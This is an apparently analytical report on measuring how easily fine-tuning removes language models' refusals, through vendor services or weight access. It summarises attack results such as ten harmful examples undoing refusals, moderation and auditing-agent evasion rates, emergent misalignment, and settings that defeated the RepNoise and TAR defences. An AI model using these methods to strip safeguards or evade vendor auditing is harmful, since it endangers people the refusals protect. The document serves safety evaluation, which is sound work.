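Reinforcement fine-tuning comes closest to letting customers choose the goal of training, because they write the grader. But OpenAI warns that it cannot improve performance on a task at which the model never succeeds, since the method works by strengthening good answers the model already gives some of the time. A model that refuses every harmful request would give the training nothing to strengthen, so failing to remove the refusals this way would be weak evidence that they are durable.

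The evaluator can watch metrics during training and later test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. OpenAI saves one after each epoch but keeps only the last three, which is a problem for anyone measuring the least effort needed to remove safety training. In a ten-epoch job, refusals might drop sharply in the first epoch, but the evaluator would receive only the models from the eighth, ninth and tenth. Finding when refusals dropped would take several shorter jobs.

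### The vendor's safety test and monitoring

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm before the customer can use it. The categories include hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. None of the descriptions mentions biological, chemical or cyber attacks, though "illicit" presumably includes some of them. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide does not disclose the pass threshold for each category. Microsoft's 2025 documentation describes a comparable test between training and deployment.

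When a vendor blocks a fine-tuned model, the evaluator knows that the training made it harmful enough to be blocked, but can't test it with their own requests and so has no harmfulness rate to report. Leaving such models out would bias the results. If an evaluator ran ten jobs and the vendor blocked the four most harmful models, the average harmfulness rate of the other six would understate how far fine-tuning had weakened the refusals. Counting the blocked models as zero would understate it even more, although zero would be the right figure for measuring what a customer could obtain.

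The test can also give different results at different times. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a version of GPT-4.1 mini failed the safety test although an earlier one, trained with the same data, settings and random seed, had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from recurring. One forum post is weak evidence, but an evaluator can guard against the problem cheaply by repeating an old job before comparing results from different months.

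The vendor's checks continue after a model passes the test. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company monitors use of its models and may hold back a response for further checks if it suspects that a user is violating its policies. If the response fails those checks, the request stops and the user receives no text. A tester who scored an empty reply as a refusal would mistake the effect of this monitoring for the model's own behavior.

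In more serious cases OpenAI may block a user's access to a model, and it says it may also restrict or block users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. A removal test involves sending hundreds of harmful requests, the kind of activity such monitoring should catch. An evaluator would be wise to get the vendor's written permission first, both to protect the account and to find out whether the monitoring will stay on during the test.

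The table sets out who controls what, based mainly on OpenAI's service.

| Stage | The evaluator controls | The evaluator sees | The vendor can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload and screening | The examples | Whether the file passes, sometimes with the categories of harm | The screening software and its thresholds |
| Method and settings | The method, epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier | The settings of the job | The methods on offer, the defaults and the underlying learning rate |
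| Training | Whether to stop early | Measures of progress and the last three checkpoints | The training software |
| Safety test | Nothing | Which categories failed | The test questions and pass thresholds |
| Use | The prompts | Answers, delays and empty replies | The monitoring, and how long the model stays available |

OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model, but a vendor can update most of the other items in the last column at any time. A test report therefore needs the model's name and the dates of each fine-tuning job and each round of questions.

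### OpenAI, Google and Amazon in late 2026

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's deprecations page. The notice covers only jobs that customers start themselves, so a government could still try to negotiate private access.

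Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they came from. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in the first days of January could use the resulting model for less than two weeks. OpenAI gave three months' notice of these shutdowns, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

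Other models had earlier shutdown dates. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, with their fine-tuned versions, to shut down on 23 October. That schedule leaves no model for reinforcement fine-tuning, which worked only with o4-mini, and leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for supervised fine-tuning.

After 14 January, outsiders will have no ordinary way to repeat an experiment on any of these models. OpenAI says it can sometimes provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but an evaluator would have to arrange this with OpenAI's sales team.

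Google is still adding models to its fine-tuning service. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers can set the number of epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size, which affects how many numbers the training can adjust, much like the rank *r* in LoRA. Google recommends using the defaults for all three in the first job.

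Google's instructions for creating a fine-tuning job list no screening step between choosing a model and starting the training. They include an optional evaluation afterwards, but the customer designs it, and the example measures fluency. Google may still run safety checks that the instructions don't mention, so an evaluator would need to ask. Google Cloud's documentation from December 2025 excluded supervised fine-tuning from its service-level guarantees, so an evaluator working to a deadline cannot count on the service being available.

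Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells fine-tuning through Bedrock, which offers models from several companies. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. According to AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026), a summary of an Amazon post, customers fine-tuning Nova can choose from one to five epochs, a learning-rate multiplier, and the number of warm-up steps (the early updates during which the learning rate rises to its full value). As with Google, an evaluator should ask Amazon which checks it applies to the data and the finished model, because a low harmfulness rate is hard to interpret without that information.

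| Service | Closed models open to supervised fine-tuning | Main settings | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash and some other Gemini models | Epochs, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier | Generally available for 3.8 Flash, with jobs run in the US or EU |
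| Amazon Bedrock | Several Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | For Nova: epochs (1 to 5), learning-rate multiplier, warm-up steps | Listed models available in US regions |

### When the tested model is not the deployed one

Most organisations that commission a safety test want to know about the model they use or plan to use, but a fine-tuning service may not offer that model. OpenAI's two guides list no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model for fine-tuning, and the newest models they list date from April 2025. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers who lose GPT-4.1. An evaluator who tested GPT-4.1 this autumn would have results for a model that will be gone by mid-January and none for its replacement.

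The gap is wider for Anthropic's models on Bedrock. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and was the smallest model of its generation, so a test of its refusals would be poor evidence about a Claude model released in 2026.

Google's service has also lagged, though by less. In April 2026, a customer asked on Google's developer forum how to replace a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down in June (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). According to the post, Google then offered no fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. By July, the examples in Google's guide used Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and 3.8 Flash followed in November. A newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, is already on the platform, and testing 3.8 Flash would give only indirect evidence about it.

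A difference in size matters because larger models usually know more, as FAR.AI's tests of Llama 3 showed. A test on a smaller model from the same family as the deployed one could therefore estimate the loss of refusals roughly correctly and still badly understate the danger. A difference in age is harder to correct for because developers change their safety training between generations. A newer model's refusals may survive more or less fine-tuning than an older model's, and evaluators can't tell which by testing only the older model.

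Fine-tuning can also change how the evaluator runs a model. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Google explains in its 2025 documentation that supervised fine-tuning trains such models on answers without the reasoning. For better performance and lower cost, it suggests turning the reasoning off or to its lowest setting when using the fine-tuned model. But if an evaluator follows this advice and compares the fine-tuned model with a deployed model that does reason, the two differ in both fine-tuning and reasoning. A fairer comparison would run the original model with the same reasoning setting.

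### Services that fine-tune open models

Cloud companies also offer fine-tuning for models whose weights are already public. In March 2026 Amazon added 12 of them to SageMaker, its platform for building and training models (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). They include gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5 72B and several smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Customers can use supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation or reinforcement fine-tuning without managing the hardware.

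Bedrock offers reinforcement fine-tuning for two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) describes how customers can write their own grading code and examine intermediate checkpoints to choose the best version. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one closed model, Nova 2 Lite, for the same method.

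These services let customers choose from more methods and see more of the training than OpenAI did in 2023, but Amazon still runs the training software. For an evaluator, the main advantage is that anyone can download the same models and fine-tune them elsewhere. If gpt-oss-20b still refused requests after a fine-tuning job on Bedrock, the evaluator could repeat the training on their own hardware to find out whether the service was the reason. Only the vendor could run that check on a closed model.

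Amazon also sells Nova Forge, a deeper form of customisation that lets companies build their own data into a model. Reddit, for example, used it to make a model for moderating posts. According to VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge AWS gives companies a path to build foundation-class models*, it works only with Amazon's Nova models, so an evaluator could not use it to test other companies' models.

### Newer defences

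A vendor can build safeguards into the training, such as RefusalGuard or a penalty on changes to the opening tokens of an answer. If it adopted either, the customer would see the same settings as before and might well conclude that the model's refusals had become more durable.

A vendor can also investigate a fine-tuning job before releasing the resulting model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tests an auditing agent, a language model that looks for signs that a customer has deliberately used fine-tuning to make a model harmful. With the best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of such jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Some of the attacks it caught had got past both content moderation of the training data and safety tests of the finished model.

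Whether those figures are good enough depends on how rare attacks are. If a share π of all jobs are attacks, the share of flagged jobs that really are attacks is

$$\frac{0.562\,\pi}{0.562\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a vendor runs 10,000 jobs and 20 of them are attacks. The agent would flag about 11 of the attacks and about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. The vendor's staff could review 111 jobs, but automatically blocking all of them would turn away many honest customers.

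An evaluator's overall chance of being caught is higher than 56.2%, because a proper removal test takes many jobs. If the agent's verdicts on different jobs were independent, four attacks in a row would have about a 4% chance of escaping detection. The verdicts probably aren't independent, since similar jobs are likely to fool the agent in similar ways, but an evaluator who varies the data and settings to find the easiest attack still gives the agent many chances to catch one. A real attacker who searched the same way would face the same risk, so detections are part of the result when the evaluator is measuring service removability, but they interfere with measuring durability.

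The agent was less successful with harmless training data that accidentally weakens refusals. The paper describes this subtle weakening as an unsolved challenge. Any organisation that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work could face it, and can check for it by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

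## What happens when the same examples are used through both routes?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues used the same harmful examples to train one model through OpenAI's service and another directly. Refusals fell sharply in both, but the model trained through the service became more harmful. This probably doesn't mean the service is the more effective route, because the models and training settings also differed.

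### The 2023 comparison

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the vendor's service. They directly trained all 7 billion weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model. They trained each model for five epochs on the same 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then gave it their 330 test requests, none of which appeared in the training data. They also trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the harmfulness rates before and after training. The starting rates vary because each kind of data came with its own system prompt.

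| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the service | Llama-2-7b-Chat, directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% to 87.0% | 0.3% to 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and worked about as well as training it on a hundred. OpenAI was already screening training data, but its checks stopped none of these examples. With 100 examples, changing the number of epochs, the only setting customers controlled, made little difference.

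Harmless data did less damage on both routes, but a rise from 5.5% to 31.8% is still large for a customer who only wanted a better assistant. Later studies of open models found similar results. For example, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became easier to attack after training on harmless mathematics, sentiment and code data, and easier still when the data included harmful examples.

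After training on harmless data, both models' refusals were also consistently weaker on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that both developers' safety data may have covered these subjects less well, or that the text used in the main training was uneven. Two models are too few to be confident that the pattern holds for others, but if it does, a test through a service could help to show which refusals are weakest, even if its harmfulness rates don't apply to direct training.

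### Other explanations for the gap

Direct training can match whatever the service does to a given model, so the higher rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo must come from differences between the models, differences in training, or chance.

The models came from different companies and had different safety training. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so outsiders can't correct for size either. Answer quality may also have affected the scores, since a weaker model could try to comply but write something too poor to earn the top score.

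The amount of training is another likely cause. Qi and colleagues trained Llama with a batch size of 10, so ten examples and five epochs gave only

$$U = \frac{5 \times 10}{10} = 5$$

updates. OpenAI chose the batch size for GPT-3.5 Turbo and did not disclose it. With a batch size of one, the same job would have made 50 updates. The gap between the models was 39 percentage points with ten examples but only 7 with fifty, when Llama received 25 updates. That is what one would expect if Llama had simply had too little training in the smallest test, although it doesn't explain why the gap was 12 points with a hundred examples.

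Different settings can close most of the remaining gap. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the same Llama model reached 87.9% after six updates, compared with the 80.0% that Qi and colleagues got with the same number of examples and the 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The number of training epochs could even determine which route appeared more effective. Qi and colleagues trained both models on a different set of ten examples. After three epochs, the harmfulness rate was 54.2% for Llama, which was trained directly, and 7.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained through the vendor's service. After ten epochs, the rates were 68.2% and 87.3%.

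The Llama test also did not use everything that access to the weights allows. Qi and colleagues assumed an attacker who uses the vendor's default or recommended training method, so that one threat model would cover both routes. That was sensible for showing that fine-tuning could undo safety training on either route, but it means the Llama figures may be well below what a determined attacker could achieve.

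### GPT-4 through the service alone

Two other teams tested GPT-4, a more capable model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service in late 2023. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained it on 340 harmful examples. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of 59 test requests (6.8%) before training and to 56 (94.9%) afterwards. The model kept most of its ability, losing 0.7 percentage points on MMLU and at most 3 points on three other benchmarks.

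The 94.9% is not comparable with the rates in the table above, because Zhan and colleagues counted an answer as a success even if it discouraged the user from acting on the harmful information it gave. The test requests also came from the same pool as the training requests, which makes a high score easier to reach. Of 16 more complex requests, the trained model answered 10 when asked directly and the other 6 after further conversation. The original model still refused those 6.

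Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245, including about $180 for preparing the data. They had to guess the price of training because they had access through a joint testing project with OpenAI, which did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to ordinary customers. Their estimate is close to the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2-Chat 70B with full access to the weights. The models, data and measures all differed, so this similarity does not show much. However, data preparation was a large part of the cost of the GPT-4 attack and would cost about the same on either route.

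*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's screening accepted the researchers' harmful data for GPT-3.5, where training on it could produce a working attack, but blocked the same data for GPT-4. Harmless data passed the screening for GPT-4, and training on it raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

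In FAR.AI's GPT-3.5 test, the model rarely refused even before training, so ten harmful examples raised its average score only from 4.33 to 4.85. Qi and colleagues, also using ten examples and the same method of judging, saw a rise from 1.13 to 4.75. The final scores are close, and the results differ mainly in how the model behaved before training. The FAR.AI researchers used a different set of 520 requests, and their prompts or the version of the model may also have differed.

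### Harmless data in 2025

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a study done on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, repeated the harmless-data comparison on newer models and got a different result. The researchers trained two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, directly with LoRA, and trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. They used 14,624 examples from each of the same two collections as Qi and colleagues, then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. After training, the open models complied with more of the requests, but GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer.

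Too little training probably doesn't explain the GPT-4o-mini result. OpenAI allowed a batch size of at most 32, while the team used 64 for the open models, so over five epochs GPT-4o-mini received about 2,285 updates and each open model about 1,145. GPT-4o-mini's updates may have been smaller, though, since OpenAI sets the underlying learning rate. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, either during training or when people used the model. OpenAI's safety test before release can't be the reason, because it can only block a model, not change it. GPT-4o-mini's refusals may also be harder to remove than the open models'. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say much about the direct effect of fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini.

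The results for the open models are also uncertain. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the paper links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction training. If they used those versions, the models had little refusal training to lose, and some of the increase could have come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

The same experiments show how much scores can vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each open model five times on each collection, changing only the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. That nine-percentage-point range is wider than the seven-point gap Qi and colleagues found in 2023 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 with fifty harmful examples. The comparison is rough because the new range includes some randomness in how the models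 wrote their answers, which Qi and colleagues had avoided. Still, a single run on each route is not enough to interpret a seven-point gap.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the questions in each collection. This raised harmfulness much less than training on the original answers. Identical examples may therefore change one model more than another, depending on how closely they resemble what each model would have written. This is a problem for any comparison between two models, even if the data and every setting match.

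### Paired work on emergent misalignment

The largest body of later work on both routes concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and several open models directly. According to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, and it didn't appear after training on secure code.

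Emergent misalignment is a different behaviour from answering harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or society. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how easily refusals can be removed, but they show how much a comparison between routes depends on the models.

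Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned, but among the open models only the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 did so consistently across two random seeds. Smaller open models showed the effect in only one run or not at all. A tester who had compared GPT-4o with a single small open model would probably have blamed the fine-tuning service for a difference that could be due to model size. The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight Llama may well have this problem.

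Direct training also let Schreiber and Goldstein see when the model became misaligned. In one run on DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any measurable misalignment, and its alignment then fell sharply. They had no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o and could only try a lower learning rate. Reducing the rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

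Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on the same data. They trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and two large Qwen models with LoRA through Tinker, a service for training open models that gives customers more control over settings. GPT-4o then rated each model's answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

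| Model | Route | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's service | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's service | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | LoRA through Tinker | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | LoRA through Tinker | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two OpenAI models were 26 points apart after training on insecure code through the same service, with the same data and settings. GPT-4o was only 7 points from Qwen3 and 14 from Qwen3.5. The choice of model can therefore produce a larger gap than any we see between the routes.

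Training on harmless, secure code barely affected the OpenAI models but lowered the alignment of both Qwen models. It also cut Qwen3's coherence score from 98.8 to 45.6, while GPT-4o's fell only from 99.5 to 98.4. The settings used for Qwen3 were apparently harsh enough to damage the model whatever the data contained, so the insecure code probably doesn't explain all of its lost alignment.

Researchers can't solve this by matching the settings, because OpenAI doesn't explain how its service trains a model. Costa and Vicente describe it as adjusting all the weights. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) describes an attempt to match an open model's settings as closely as possible on OpenAI's service. The researchers found no explanation of the learning-rate multiplier in the documentation and assumed that the service used LoRA. If the service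 trained all the models in the same way, at least one of these descriptions must be wrong.

### How to test one model on both routes

No published study seems to have tested the same model through both routes. Only the vendor could do this with a closed model, but any evaluator could train one copy of an open model under restrictions that imitate a fine-tuning service and another copy without them.

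The evaluator would start with a model that refuses almost all harmful requests, and write a program to simulate the vendor's service. The program would screen each file of examples, train with one fixed method, and offer only the settings that a vendor offers. It would release the trained model only if the model passed a safety test. In the unrestricted condition, the evaluator could use any data, method and settings, including the edit that erases the refusal direction.

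Comparing only these two conditions would give the total effect of the restrictions but not the effect of each. Varying the checks and the training settings separately gives four conditions.

| | Vendor's method and settings | Any method and settings |
|---|---|---|
| **With the vendor's checks** | Simulated service | Checks only |
| **Without the checks** | Fixed settings only | Weight-level access |

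The evaluator would estimate removability, *R*, in each condition. The total effect then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{R_{\text{service}}}{R_{\text{weights}}} = \frac{R_{\text{service}}}{R_{\text{fixed}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{fixed}}}{R_{\text{weights}}}$$

Here *R*<sub>fixed</sub> is the number of examples needed to remove the safety training with the vendor's settings but without its checks. The first factor is how many times the checks multiply the number of examples needed, and the second is the same for the fixed settings. Suppose removal took 400 examples in the simulated service, 100 without the checks and 20 with weight-level access. The checks would have multiplied the number by four and the fixed settings by five, for a total of twenty.

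Both factors should be at least one, so a measured value below one would mean the evaluator had not searched hard enough in the freer condition. If no attack succeeds in the simulated service, *R*<sub>service</sub> has no finite estimate, and the evaluator can compare harmfulness rates at a fixed budget instead. The checks-only condition shows whether the checks hinder an attacker less when the attacker can choose the settings.

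An evaluator who runs a simulated service can also test the models that fail the service's safety check, which a real vendor would withhold. Their harmfulness rates would show how much of the service's apparent safety comes from blocking bad models rather than from refusals that survive training.

Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds. If the true harmfulness rate is 80%, sampling 330 requests gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, and any variation between training runs adds to that. The evaluator should use the same test requests, judge and system prompt throughout, and include runs on harmless data to detect general damage like that in Qwen3.

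A simulation can't include safeguards that a real vendor keeps secret. An evaluator could look for these by repeating one of Amazon's open-model jobs on their own hardware, after checking that the two copies of the model are the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that a company hosting an open model may have compressed, fine-tuned or otherwise changed it. An existing method, Model Equality Testing, tests for this statistically by comparing samples of the two copies' answers. If the answers differ before training, a difference afterwards can't be attributed to the fine-tuning service.

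Training would be cheap on a small model. *Badllama 3* puts the cost of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B at less than $0.50. If an evaluator tried 40 combinations of settings in each of the two conditions with free choice, and one in each of the others, with five seeds per combination, each size of dataset would require 410 runs. These would cost about $200 and take 34 hours on one GPU. Judging the answers would add to the cost, and a larger model would cost much more, but almost any evaluator could afford a first version.

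## How much do data screening and fixed settings change the result?

Most restrictions in a fine-tuning service lower the harmfulness rate measured in a removal test, so the model's refusals look more durable than they would to someone with direct access to the weights. Researchers have measured this effect for only some restrictions. The effect varies so much between models and datasets that an evaluator can't correct for it by applying a single factor to every result.

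By the definition of removability, safety training is at least as removable with direct access to the weights as through a fine-tuning service, because someone with the weights can use every procedure the service allows and many others. This holds only when comparing the best attack on each side. Someone who trains a model directly with badly chosen settings can still get a lower rate than a vendor's well-chosen defaults would give.

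### Screening the examples

Screening hardly affected the result in 2023. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through three public moderation tools, checking the requests and the answers separately.

| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

OpenAI's check on uploaded training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, perhaps because OpenAI had made it less sensitive than its public tool. GPT-4, as the judge, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so they weren't hard to recognise. A vendor willing to pay for a better classifier could already have caught them.

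Classifiers have since improved. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also treats openly harmful examples as something detectors can filter out. Vendors don't publish their detection rates, but an evaluator who repeated the 2023 test today should expect the vendor to reject the file.

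The effect on the estimate also depends on what the vendor does with a flag. Suppose the software catches each harmful example with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the vendor rejects any file with at least one flag. A file of *n* harmful examples then passes with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance that ten examples all go undetected is about 9% at a detection rate of 21% and roughly one in 700 million at 87%. If the vendor instead deleted the flagged examples and trained on the rest, 13 of 100 would remain at the higher detection rate, and ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The same classifier could block the test or leave the harmfulness rate almost unchanged, depending on what the vendor does with flagged examples. These figures only illustrate how much that rule matters, because they assume independent verdicts and real verdicts aren't independent.

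Screening is much less reliable against data designed to avoid it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* reports that OpenAI's newer moderation model flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets tested.

Screening also does little to stop ordinary data from accidentally weakening refusals. According to *DataShield* (2026), standard filters, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool, fail to detect the harmless-looking examples that cause this. Screening therefore still lets an evaluator learn a good deal through a service about whether a customer's normal fine-tuning will erode refusals, but the evaluator may learn nothing about the effect of openly harmful data.

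### Limits on the data

A service can also limit the share of harmful training data, either by an explicit rule or because its screening rejects files above a certain share. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this share on Google's service, which did not screen data at the time. Compared with training on harmful data mixed with harmless data, training on only harmful data raised harmfulness by about 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by only 10 to 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

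A cap on the total number of examples matters less for ordinary refusal training, which ten examples can undo. It could matter for a model with a special defence such as RepNoise, which trains the model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into random noise. *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, reports in its appendix that an attack using 10,000 examples and a high learning rate defeated it, with a harmfulness score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator using a service that accepted fewer examples might have missed that attack and reported that the defence held.

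### Learning rate and epochs

A vendor that sets a low learning rate will probably make refusals look more durable. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless data, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to its refusals. They started with Meta's recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, and then tried 0.00005 with batches of 16, 32 and 64. The recommended settings did less damage, so a test that used only those would have underestimated the loss. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers have generally not explored how the learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) affect the loss of safety.

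Studies appear to disagree on how the number of epochs affects harmfulness. Fraser and colleagues point out that Qi and colleagues found a small fall in harmfulness between one and five epochs, while Lyu and colleagues (2024) found a general rise. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), going from one epoch to three usually made little difference to how small models responded to harmful requests in English. When the requests were in the language of the training data, the extra epochs sometimes made models comply less, perhaps because the models had become less capable.

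In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), by contrast, the number of epochs had a large effect. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 1.5% of the time before training on harmful data and nearly every time within 20 epochs of it.

These results are compatible if the model loses most of its refusals during one stretch of training. Until that stretch ends, extra epochs raise the harmfulness rate. After it, few refusals are left to remove, and more training may start to make the model's answers worse. A limit on epochs would then bias the estimate only if it stopped training before most of the refusals were gone. Amazon's limit of five epochs for its Nova models might make a large difference with a small training file and none with a large one, because a small file gives fewer updates per epoch.

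The limit on epochs matters more if the vendor uses a defence during training. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* also compares four such defences. All of them significantly delayed the rise in successful attacks, but none prevented it. An evaluator who could train for only a few epochs might mistake the delay for lasting protection.

### Safeguards that failed when the test changed

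The best evidence that fixed settings can mislead comes from tests of defences designed to resist fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two such defences, RepNoise and TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues), using the models their developers had released.

In the original tests, a RepNoise model reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first scrambles a model's representations of dangerous subjects, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The retest of TAR used the biology questions from WMDP, on which random guessing scores 25%.

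Qi, Wei and colleagues first reran the original attacks almost unchanged. The original code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the order and ran each attack five times. The attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, well below the 5,000 its developers claimed it could withstand. They then changed other details, most of which a developer would consider routine.

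| Change to the test | Defence | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data, best of five runs | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | At two of three learning rates, almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| Shuffled data, best of five runs | TAR | Accuracy near 25% in two attacks, about 45% in a third | Above 60% in all three |
| Standard training software | RepNoise | Varied between runs | Consistently as vulnerable as the undefended model |
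| Longer warm-up, then a falling learning rate | TAR | Attack sometimes failed | Attack consistently recovered most of the accuracy |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | TAR | Attack partly succeeded | Attack largely succeeded |
| Different prompt format, with answers read in full | TAR, first version | About 25%, before any attack | Above 45%, before any attack |

The fifth row, which makes its comparison with full fine-tuning at the same settings, needs a qualification because Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA largely broke TAR. But LoRA accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks, so it had little effect on the average, which was the paper's main result. An attacker needs only one method that works, and readers could not tell from the average that LoRA was one.

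The warm-up result helps explain why TAR had seemed to work. The original attack raised the learning rate to its full value over 30 steps and then held it constant. When Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked a TAR model with these settings, the first few updates were enormous and the training error jumped. They suspect that these updates damaged the model too badly for it to recover the knowledge. When they extended the warm-up to 100 steps and then reduced the rate gradually, the first updates stayed small and the error fell smoothly towards zero. TAR may therefore have depended on unstable training, which an attacker can fix with a standard technique.

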